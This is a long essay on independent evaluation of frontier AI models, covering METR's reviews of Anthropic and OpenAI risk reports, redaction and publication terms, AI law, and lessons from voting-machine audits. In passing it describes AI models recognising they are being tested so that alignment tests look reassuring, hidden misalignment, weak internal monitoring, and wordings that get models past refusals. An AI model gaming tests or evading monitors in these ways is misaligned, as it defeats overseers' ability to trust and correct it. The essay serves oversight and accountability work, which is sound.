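Testing alone could not rule out that the way OpenAI had built the model made these results misleading. METR therefore sent OpenAI an "assurance checklist" of questions. The answers made METR more confident in the results, according to its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025). A checklist takes little effort and can provide information that no outside test can reveal, but it depends on the company knowing the answers and giving them honestly.

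In METR's reviews of Anthropic, the company writes a report arguing that the risk from its models is low, and METR looks for weaknesses in the argument. The first review, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), covered the risk that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 might act on their own in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe. Anthropic gave METR its report both with and without redactions, along with internal materials and written answers, and let METR interview staff. METR agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible.

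METR had both versions, so it could see what the public would miss and judge whether Anthropic had good reason to withhold it. Anthropic still chose the evidence, however, so a reviewer working this way can find gaps in the argument but may never learn about a test the company left out.

For the Opus 4.6 report in February 2026, Anthropic supplied the unredacted text and answered more than two dozen questions (METR, 2026). The conclusion was again that the risk was very low but not negligible. However, METR (2026) thought several supporting claims were weak without more analysis and experiments.

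METR disagreed with Anthropic mainly about the alignment assessment, the tests meant to show whether the model behaves as its developers intend. METR feared that the tests were less sensitive because the model recognised it was being tested. It also knew of some minor misbehaviour that the tests had missed and suspected there was more.

METR added that it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. So some of its confidence came from public evidence. That kind of evidence does not exist before a company releases a model, which is when a confidential review could be most useful.

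METR published two reviews of this report, one of the text it first received and one of Anthropic's revision, and recommended that people read the first. It did the same in May for a section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on whether AI could dangerously speed up AI research. METR (2026) found that the original section did not adequately support its conclusion. Publishing both reviews let readers see what METR had objected to before Anthropic made changes, whereas publishing only the second would have made Anthropic's first draft look better than it was.

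### The October 2026 review

The review that reveals most about withheld evidence concerned a later report, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), which has a long section called "Misalignment in high-stakes settings". A misaligned model has goals or behaviour that differ from what its developers intended. The section deals mainly with Claude Mythos 5 and a model identified only as "Model 2", and its argument rests on eight claims.

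The first claim is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Other claims are that known misalignment would do little harm, that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that Anthropic's safeguards would probably limit the damage from most kinds of misalignment. These safeguards include automated monitoring of what models do inside the company.

Anthropic supports the claim about hidden misalignment with four arguments, based on its experience with earlier models, its experience with training processes designed to be adversarial, the way it trained the models in question, and its alignment assessment. It judges that each argument alone makes hidden misalignment "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", and that together they make it "very unlikely".

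Combining arguments in this way works only if they don't share a weakness. A model that recognised tests could make the alignment assessment look reassuring, and similar models could have done the same in earlier assessments, so two of the four arguments would fail together. Anthropic lists evaluation awareness among the section's limitations.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed this argument for METR. They worked only from the internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July 2026. But they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and less on the safeguards and alignment training.

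Agreement that the risk is low is much less reassuring if it rests mainly on the models being unable to do enough damage, because the conclusion may not hold for the next, more capable model. Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there was one.

The internal version contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public. These examples led the reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. In their judgment, someone who read only the public report would have overestimated the monitoring and been unable to discover the error.

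The reviewers could tell the public that the withheld examples made Anthropic's monitoring look worse, without describing the examples. This is valuable because people otherwise tend to assume that a redacted passage contains only technical detail. But other experts still cannot judge how much weaker the monitoring was, or whether the examples support METR's interpretation.

Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. It made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions during Anthropic's prior review. METR made minor changes after Anthropic's comments, mostly to clarify wording but also to improve some of the methodology.

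The published criticism is blunt, which is good evidence that Anthropic did not use its veto to soften this review. A veto could still do harm, because a reviewer who knows that the company can stop publication may write more cautiously, and the public might never hear of a blocked review. There is no sign that either happened here. Jurkovic and colleagues had started work before Anthropic offered METR broader access, and they expected different terms in future.

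### Who controls the published text

The terms of METR's other reviews varied considerably.

| Review | Company's control over publication | What the public learned about omissions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, August 2025 | OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text | A METR employee listed the redactions in an online comment |
| Internal AI agents at four companies, early 2026 | No approval of the report, but each company could request redactions or withdraw quietly | METR stated that no redaction mattered to its conclusions unless the report said so |
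| Misalignment at Anthropic, October 2026 | Veto and redaction | METR stated that Anthropic had redacted nothing |
| AI research at Anthropic, November 2026 | Redaction of any non-public information | METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them |

OpenAI had the most control over the wording. METR evaluated GPT-5 under a standard nondisclosure agreement and sent OpenAI an interim report on August 1, 2025, six days before publication. Sato, a METR employee, later wrote that the public version left out details and exact wording from the assurance checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about the interim report. He wrote that none of the redactions affected METR's conclusions or tone, and he considered OpenAI's review reasonable for a public report that METR had not intended as a robust form of oversight.

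His list is more useful than a general assurance because it lets readers judge what they are missing. The checklist is probably its most important item. METR trusted its test results partly because of OpenAI's answers, but readers could not see exactly what METR had asked or what OpenAI had promised. That November, METR disclosed that OpenAI had again required approval, this time for the report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

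Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI accepted less control over METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of the risk that AI agents working inside a company might operate outside its control. No company could veto the report, but each could withdraw without publicity. That option may have helped persuade the four competitors to join an untried exercise. But it weakens the report as a picture of the industry, because a company with bad results could easily have withdrawn to avoid publishing them.

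In November 2026 METR published two reports on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. For these reports, METR had much deeper access to Anthropic, including the private version of the August risk report and extensive other data. The speedup matters for safety because a company whose models do much of the work of building their successors might advance faster than anyone can check the results.

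METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low. But METR thought it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR was able to publish this finding even though it was awkward for Anthropic.

In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss, but some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted removed.

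Anthropic's reason for the redactions has some merit. If rapid AI progress is dangerous, publishing a faster way to do AI research could increase the danger as well as weaken Anthropic's advantage. But a company that only wanted to protect its business could give the same reason, and outsiders cannot tell how many of the redactions were necessary.

METR also reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about how to combine it. A trustworthy summary of a clear test result loses little. Redaction does the most harm when experts could reasonably disagree about what the evidence means, because readers who get only one group's conclusion cannot know what another group would have concluded.

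Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who studies the risks of advanced AI, had raised this problem six weeks earlier in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). She thinks outside groups can usefully verify companies' claims but worries that auditing is premature, because an auditor needs a clear claim and an accepted way to check it. Nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control. It is also hard to tell whether a model does well on alignment tests because it is well behaved or because its training taught it to pass them.

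Cotra concludes that the evidence itself needs to be public, because researchers cannot develop safety standards from judgments they cannot inspect. Her argument is strong for questions of method, such as how a company tests for misalignment and how often its monitoring fails, but weaker for information such as weapons instructions, which may only be safe to check confidentially. METR's experience in November suggests that deeper access does little for public understanding if the company can redact most of what reviewers learn.

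### Reviewers who depend on the company

Anthropic can decide how much reviewers see and publish. In September 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. He compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, concluded that it is not. Gyges argued that METR, unlike a bank supervisor, has no legal authority, and that Anthropic could withdraw its access at any time. Gyges also thought METR had too few staff and was too close to the people it reviewed. METR had disclosed that some of its employees had strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it worked in a shared research centre that hosted some of those companies' employees. Gyges argued that under the rules for financial auditors, METR would probably have to withdraw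 as a reviewer.

Anthropic announced the new access on October 15. It gave six METR employees equipment, workspace and access to internal tools, but kept the right to require redaction of certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI company Hugging Face, said that access is not enough without expertise and tests that others can repeat.

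The reviews METR published over the next three weeks are some evidence against the charge that it was too close to Anthropic to be critical. The objection about authority remains, because METR could criticise Anthropic's report but could not make the company change its tests, keep a model off the market or release the redacted evidence.

METR does not accept payment for its evaluations, though AI companies have given it free access to their models. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports since 2023, 12 of which METR produced in partnership with developers. The other three cover models that anyone can download and run, from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen. Evaluators can test such models without permission, but they need a developer's cooperation to study its unreleased models or see its internal test records.

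Payment may become a bigger issue as the work grows. In September 2026 Anthropic chose Accenture, a large consulting company, as another embedded evaluator. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) reports that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Accenture has more staff than METR, but with that much money at stake it also has more reason to keep its client happy. Anthropic acknowledged that there was no settled way to fund independent evaluation, and no standard for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

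### Standards and proposals

METR's staff contributed to two standards for more ordinary evaluations (METR, 2025). STREAM sets out what a company should publish so that readers can judge how rigorous its evaluations were. So far it deals with tests related to chemical and biological weapons, where companies have the best reasons to withhold the questions themselves. AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard, covers the independence, access and transparency of outside evaluations.

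A company could follow STREAM without giving outsiders any access. Readers would then know more about its tests but would still have to trust its account of the results. An outside evaluation can check that account, but the public needs to know what the evaluators saw and who could change their report.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by Miles Brundage and co-authors, proposes a more ambitious system in which auditors have deep, secure access to non-public information. It defines four levels of assurance, ranging from an audit of particular systems over a limited period to continuous checking that would work even if the company tried to deceive the auditors. METR's October review was based on a single document that Anthropic had written and offered no protection against such deception.

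*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Shayne Longpre and his co-authors, concerns people who find flaws in AI systems from outside, without any contract. It proposes standard forms for reporting flaws, and disclosure programmes in which companies promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow the rules. It also calls for a way to pass reports on to other developers, because a method that defeats one model's safeguards often works on another's. These measures would help researchers who test released models but would not give them a company's internal results.

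### What the law requires

The law gives regulators more access than it gives independent reviewers. Under the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose AI model or appoint independent experts to do it, and can demand access to the model, including its source code. But the experts work for the Commission and must protect confidential information, so the Act does not give them a right to publish their findings.

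A voluntary code of practice that accompanies the Act comes closer to giving evaluators a right to publish. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree to give suitable independent evaluators access to their most capable models after release. They also promise not to take legal action against evaluators who follow certain rules, and normally cannot delay publication by more than 30 business days. They can ask for longer in exceptional cases, such as when publication would make a serious risk worse. These terms are much better for evaluators than a veto, but they cover tests of a model, not the company's confidential evaluation records.

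California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish their safety policies and, when they release a new model, to report how much outside evaluators helped assess its catastrophic risks. It does not require developers to give evaluators access. A developer can redact the published documents to protect trade secrets or public safety, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the unredacted versions for five years.

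Elsewhere, reviewers have mostly had to rely on promises. In 2026, Anthropic and other companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, pledging to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. Such a pledge leaves much to negotiation. Under its agreement with METR, Anthropic met the pledge while keeping most of the key evidence out of METR's November report.

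## Which terms of the voting reviews suit AI evaluation

Anthropic's chief executive compared outside evaluators to bank supervisors, and Gyges judged them by the standards for financial auditors. Voting-machine reviewers resemble AI evaluators more closely in one way, because both have to negotiate access to something a company keeps secret and then want to publish what they find. But the voting reviewers examined fixed software with faults that a vendor could repair, so we can only infer how their terms would apply to AI, and some of the terms need changing.

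### Power over the developer

Reviewers need someone who can make the company cooperate. ES&S refused to give California its source code until the company's certification was at risk. Union County, New Jersey, had no such power over Sequoia and gave up on a review when the company threatened to sue.

AI evaluators are mostly in Union County's position. Gyges pointed out that Anthropic can take back any authority it gives METR.

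The European Commission's power comes closest to California's. Under Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, it can ask a company to restrict a general-purpose model, withdraw it from the market or recall it. A company that refuses can be fined up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also appoint independent experts to evaluate a model, so in principle it could commission a review and act on the result, as Bowen did.

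The European Commission's position is still weaker than that of California's secretary of state. California counties could use only voting machines that the state had approved, so a vendor that kept refusing to cooperate lost its customers there. Neither the AI Act nor California's SB 53 requires a developer to get approval before releasing a model, so the Commission would have to make a case against a product that people were already using. Withdrawing a model from the market also might not stop the company from using it internally, and nobody can recall copies that people have downloaded.

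American federal law may change. In October 2026 a draft AI bill by Anthropic leaked. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes it as a variation on another bill, the Frontier Act, stronger in some ways and weaker in others. Mowshowitz doubted that it was better than passing no bill, because it would have overridden so much state law.

Without a public authority to require a review, a large customer could require one in its purchase contract, as Utah did with Diebold. A government agency that buys AI services could do the same, though it could threaten only to take its own business elsewhere. Developers could also agree that anyone who withdraws from a review will be named publicly. The four companies in METR's study of early 2026 could leave quietly, so they had little to lose by leaving.

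The commissioning body should also be independent of the developer. Anthropic says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, which helps with financial independence. Operational independence is harder, because METR's embedded employees use Anthropic's equipment and offices and can't do this work without its permission.

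### The right to publish

Reviewers should settle the right to publish before they see anything secret. New Jersey's experts could reject the court's first order because they had not yet read Sequoia's code. This term suits AI evaluation unchanged, and may matter more there because an evaluator who has seen one model usually hopes to see the next and so has a reason to avoid a dispute with the developer.

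*Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic now has no veto over the conclusions of the METR employees embedded there. Jurkovic and colleagues did their October review under older terms that allowed a veto.

But a right to publish is much less useful if the company can redact whatever it likes, as METR's November reports showed. An agreement should therefore forbid the company from vetoing publication and list the acceptable reasons for a redaction.

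The developer should have no power to approve the conclusions either. ES&S asked Florida for something close to that power in 2006, and the state's reviewers said they never agreed to it. AI developers seem to be coming to accept this limit. For the early 2026 study, METR wrote a private report for each company, but no company had editorial control over the public report. Even in November, METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk.

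Those conclusions can correct a company's own wording. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic described the speedup from AI as significant but smaller than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was more tentative, with a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

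Anthropic's public statement may well have been accurate, but it made the figure sound further from two than the company's own estimate was. A developer with power over the conclusions could have blocked publication of that objection by arguing that its own wording was correct.

### A date for the report, but not for everything in it

California's reviewers could talk about their findings 45 days after delivering their report, or sooner if the state published it. New Jersey's experts had to wait 30 days. In both states the reviewers knew when the waiting period would end, at least until the New Jersey judge changed her order.

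AI evaluators need a publication date for the same reason, but the delay before it serves a different purpose. A voting vendor could in theory use the delay to repair the software before attackers read about the flaw. If the flaw is a badly designed test, there is usually nothing to protect while the developer redesigns it, so the delay only has to allow time for checking facts and preparing a reply, and a few weeks are enough.

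Dangerous knowledge, such as a workable method for making a pathogen more harmful, should have no automatic release date. The method would be just as dangerous after a 90-day delay, and once it is public, the developer can't remove the danger with an update.

Ways around a model's safeguards are more like software flaws. If a certain wording gets a model to answer questions it should refuse, the developer may be able to block that wording, and the reviewers can then describe the problem in general terms. They may still have to be careful in what they describe, because the same wording might work on another company's model.

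The publication date should also depend on when people need the report. Voting reviewers had to finish before an election. An AI review is most useful before a model's release, when the developer can still change its plans. California's "whichever is sooner" is a good pattern. The report could come out a fixed number of days after the reviewers deliver it, or on the day of the model's release if that is earlier. A developer that wanted the full period for corrections would then have to start the review early enough.

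### Faults that are hard to demonstrate

A code reviewer can often show that a fault is real by triggering it. In Ohio, Butler and colleagues found that the settings file for Hart's ballot scanner contained a disabled option to accept duplicate ballots. They enabled it through an open network port and ran a test election with photocopies of a single marked ballot. The scanner accepted the copies, and Hart's central software counted the votes. Hart could hardly deny the fault after that, though it could still argue that nobody would manage to exploit it in a real election.

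Problems with AI evaluations are rarely so clear. In its May 2026 review of Anthropic's report on automated research, METR criticised a survey for its sample size, its framing and the granularity of its questions. These serious objections weaken the evidence but don't show that the conclusion is wrong, because a better survey might have given the same answer.

Voting experts sometimes had this difficulty too. In New Jersey, Appel and colleagues could not measure how often poll workers forgot to activate the machine and a vote was lost as a result. In one precinct, 283 voters received slips entitling them to vote in the Democratic primary, but the machines recorded only 280 votes. The three missing votes are consistent with the flaw but don't prove that it caused them, and the experts called for further research.

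This is the usual situation in AI evaluation, so an AI report has to publish more of its evidence than a voting report did. Readers of the Sequoia report could accept that someone had checked the code and found a fixed key, but readers who learn that three experts consider a test "inadequate" need to know what the test was like and why the experts thought so.

Cotra wants outside scientists to be able to read an evaluator's report and form their own views. They would have to trust the evaluator not to lie, but they would not have to trust its judgment. She says this would also let readers tell competent evaluators from overly friendly ones. She accepts some limits. METR's report on an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face had an appendix on methods, but METR did not publish its prompts or code.

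This also affects Ohio's rule that a second reviewer had to confirm every flaw. Agreement between two reviewers is good evidence when each has independently got a scanner to count photocopies, but less so when both think a biology test is too easy, because they may share a mistaken idea of what makes biology hard. The rule is still useful for catching errors of fact, but on questions of judgment the reviewers should also publish their disagreements. METR did something like this in November when, according to Brinsa, it presented a major estimate as the judgment of most of the staff who had worked on the assessment.

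### An annex with real secrets in it

Ohio's team leaders could assure the public that their confidential annex, which mainly told experts where to look in the vendors' code, added nothing of technical importance to the public report. A confidential annex also works for an AI developer's commercial secrets, such as the names of internal tools or the exact amount of computing power used in training.

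It doesn't work for dangerous biology, because the annex may contain the review's most important finding, so reviewers can't honestly claim that the public is missing nothing. They can instead publish how many findings they withheld, why they withheld each one, and whether it makes the risk look higher or lower. Jurkovic and colleagues did roughly this when they disclosed that Anthropic's withheld examples made its monitoring look weaker.

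The annex also needs better protection in AI evaluation, because a model's correct answers about a dangerous pathogen might be all a thief needs. The Sequoia annex listed line numbers, which would have been of little use without the code.

Attackers already target evaluators. In March 2026, attackers stole a key that gave METR access to publicly available models and used a substantial amount of its credit, according to METR (2026). In May, attackers searched its systems for weaknesses and tried and failed to reach internal data through an entry point METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers saw nothing sensitive in either case, but it considered both incidents near misses and spent more on security afterwards.

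Blaze and colleagues destroyed their copies of Sequoia's material on the day they delivered their report. AI reviewers should do the same with hazardous material or, better, never take it off the developer's premises. But the developer should not hold the only copy of the annex, because later reviewers would have to ask the developer for the record of its own failings. The commissioning body could keep a sealed copy if it can store it securely.

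### Letting later reviewers read it

The best argument for giving later reviewers the annex at the start is that the Penn State team lost many hours without it in Ohio's review.

The need is greater in AI evaluation, because reviewers return to the same company every few months to examine a new model and a revised test. They must check whether the developer corrected the old problems. For its May 2026 review, METR used some non-public information that Anthropic had shared for an earlier one, according to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. A different evaluator would have had to start without it. This matters in practice because Anthropic now also works with Accenture and SecureBio, a biosecurity group.

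Access should depend on how hazardous the material is. Any later reviewer of the same company should get the parts about test design on the first day, under the same confidentiality terms as the original team. Fewer people should read the hazardous parts, and only under supervision. Premier's conditions, which included lawyers in the room and limits on note-taking, were hard to justify for a list of software flaws. Similar conditions would be reasonable for instructions that could help someone make a weapon, provided reviewers can read the instructions at the start of their review.

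A review of a different company is harder, because the annex may reveal one developer's methods to people who also work with its competitors. Cotra notes that companies have found it very difficult to share such information privately. The reviewers could describe in general terms a fault that other companies might have, without identifying the developer.

### Who decides a disputed passage

An independent judge in New Jersey ruled on Sequoia's trade-secret claims, but the public waited almost two years for the last passages. AI evaluators have the opposite problem, since Anthropic can decide about a redaction quickly but is ruling on its own request. When METR reviewed the report on Claude Opus 4.6, it read the five passages that Anthropic had cut and assessed the cuts against four criteria. METR could tell the public what it thought of the cuts but could not restore any of the text.

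An AI review needs a deadline of days and an arbiter whom both sides choose before the work starts. The arbiter has to understand the subject. A judge can learn enough trade-secret law to decide whether a password belongs in a report, but it takes a specialist to decide whether a paragraph would help someone make a weapon.

The agreement should also settle what happens if the arbiter rules late. If the developer says a passage is dangerous, it should stay out until the arbiter has decided, since publishing it by mistake could kill people. If the developer says only that the passage would help competitors, it should go in. Publishing it by mistake would also be irreversible, but the harm would be financial, and the developer would have helped to choose an arbiter who could meet the deadline.

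Some claims, like Anthropic's reason for its November redactions, are not clearly about either safety or business. The arbiter should decide which kind of claim it is before applying the rule, because otherwise a developer could describe every trade secret as a danger to the public.

### What the reviewers did not examine

The Sequoia team's contract made its target clear by listing ten components, nine of them with version numbers. Blaze and colleagues spent about two pages on the limits of their work, and they listed voter registration and election law among the things they had not studied.

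AI reviewers should copy this practice, but their list has to include things that a voting reviewer could take for granted. The version that the California team reviewed stayed in use in some counties for another twelve years, but an AI model may have a successor before its review is published. METR's May 2026 review covered Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models, but not the newer Claude Mythos Preview. The document under review can also change. Anthropic revised its report on Opus 4.6 between February 11 and March 3, 2026, while METR was reviewing it. METR explained the differences in an appendix and promised another update if the public version changed in a way that affected its opinion.

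A useful statement would therefore list the model version, the test version, the dates, the tools the model could use, and anything the developer refused to supply. It should also specify when readers should stop relying on the findings, such as when the developer releases a more capable model or gives the old one new tools. Voting reports rarely needed such a warning, because any change to the software required a new certification.

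### An invented review

Suppose a developer has a 200-question test of whether its model could help an amateur make a biological weapon. The developer has announced that the model answered 76 questions correctly, or 38 percent, and that it would add stronger safeguards at 50 percent. It publishes none of the questions or answers.

A public agency commissions a review by a biologist, a statistician and an AI engineer. They have 20 working days, or 60 person-days, starting when the complete material arrives. The biologist spends about half an hour on each question, for a total of 100 hours, or 12.5 working days. The team reserves 12 person-days for a second member to confirm each finding and nine for writing, which leaves 39 for the examination.

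They make 12 findings.

| Finding | Where it goes |
|---|---|
| 1. The tested model was five weeks older than the released one | Public |
| 2. The tested model could not search the internet, but customers' version can | Public |
| 3. The developer chose the 50 percent limit after seeing an early score | Public |
| 4. The experts' score, used for comparison, came from only six people | Public |
| 5. Eighteen questions nearly repeat other questions | Public |
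| 6. The model's written reasoning mentioned a possible test in 9 percent of its answers | Public |
| 7. The developer counted 40 refusals as wrong answers | Public, without the topics |
| 8. The answer key was wrong for 11 questions that the model had answered correctly | Public, without the questions or answers |
| 9. The test leaves out a necessary stage of the work | Public, without naming the stage |
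| 10. Two graders disagreed about a fifth of the longer answers | Public, without the sample answers |
| 11. A certain wording gets the model to answer questions it had refused | Annex only, until the developer fixes it |
| 12. One of the model's answers improves on a known dangerous method | Annex only, with no release date |

The public report also states that the annex holds two more findings, that the reviewers withheld both for safety, and that both make the risk look higher. The reviewers tell the developer about finding 11 as soon as they confirm it, so that the developer can start on a repair.

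Findings 7 and 8 matter most to a reader. Correcting the answer key raises the score from 76 to 87 out of 200, or 43.5 percent. That is still below the limit, but it counts all 40 refusals as failures. If someone can get past the refusals, the model needs only 13 correct answers among those 40 to reach 100, or 50 percent. It answered 87 of the other 160 correctly, about 54 percent, and at that rate it would get about 22 of the 40 right and finish with 109, well over the limit.

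The refused questions may be harder than the others, so this is an estimate. The developer should repeat the test with a version of the model that does not refuse. But the public now has good reason to doubt the announcement that the model is below the limit.

The calendar runs as follows.

| Working day | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 | The complete material arrives |
| 20 | The reviewers deliver the report and annex to the agency and the developer |
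| 25 | Deadline for the developer to correct facts and list disputed passages, with reasons |
| 27 | The reviewers answer |
| 30 | The arbiter rules |
| 35 | The agency publishes the report, with the developer's reply attached |

On day 25 the developer points out that the tested model was four weeks older than the released one. The reviewers check the records and correct finding 1. The developer also wants to move findings 7 and 8 entirely into the annex. It argues that the number of refusals would help people looking for gaps in its safeguards, and that the errors in the answer key are commercially sensitive.

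The arbiter, a biosecurity specialist, keeps finding 7 because readers can't work out from a total of 40 which topics the model refuses. Finding 8 also stays, except for a sentence naming the field where most of the errors occurred. The developer had not objected to that sentence on safety grounds, but the arbiter noticed that it pointed to a dangerous topic. The report comes out on day 35, seven weeks after the material arrived. If the arbiter had missed the deadline, finding 8 would have gone in anyway, and finding 7 would have waited for the ruling.

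Now suppose the agreement is the same except that the developer must approve the report. The developer still corrects the date in finding 1 and accepts the other findings about the age of the model, the small group of experts and the repeated questions, but it refuses to approve findings 7 and 8. The arbiter can't overrule it. Day 35 no longer has any effect because the agency can't publish without the developer's consent, so the reviewers can only accept the cuts or publish nothing.

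If they accept, the public reads only eight of the ten findings. The report looks critical and independent, and everything in it is correct, but it lacks the two findings readers need to recalculate the score. They see 38 percent and a list of faults that don't obviously change it. A note that the developer had removed two findings would at least warn readers, as METR's statements about redactions did in November, but they still wouldn't know that the model may be over the limit.
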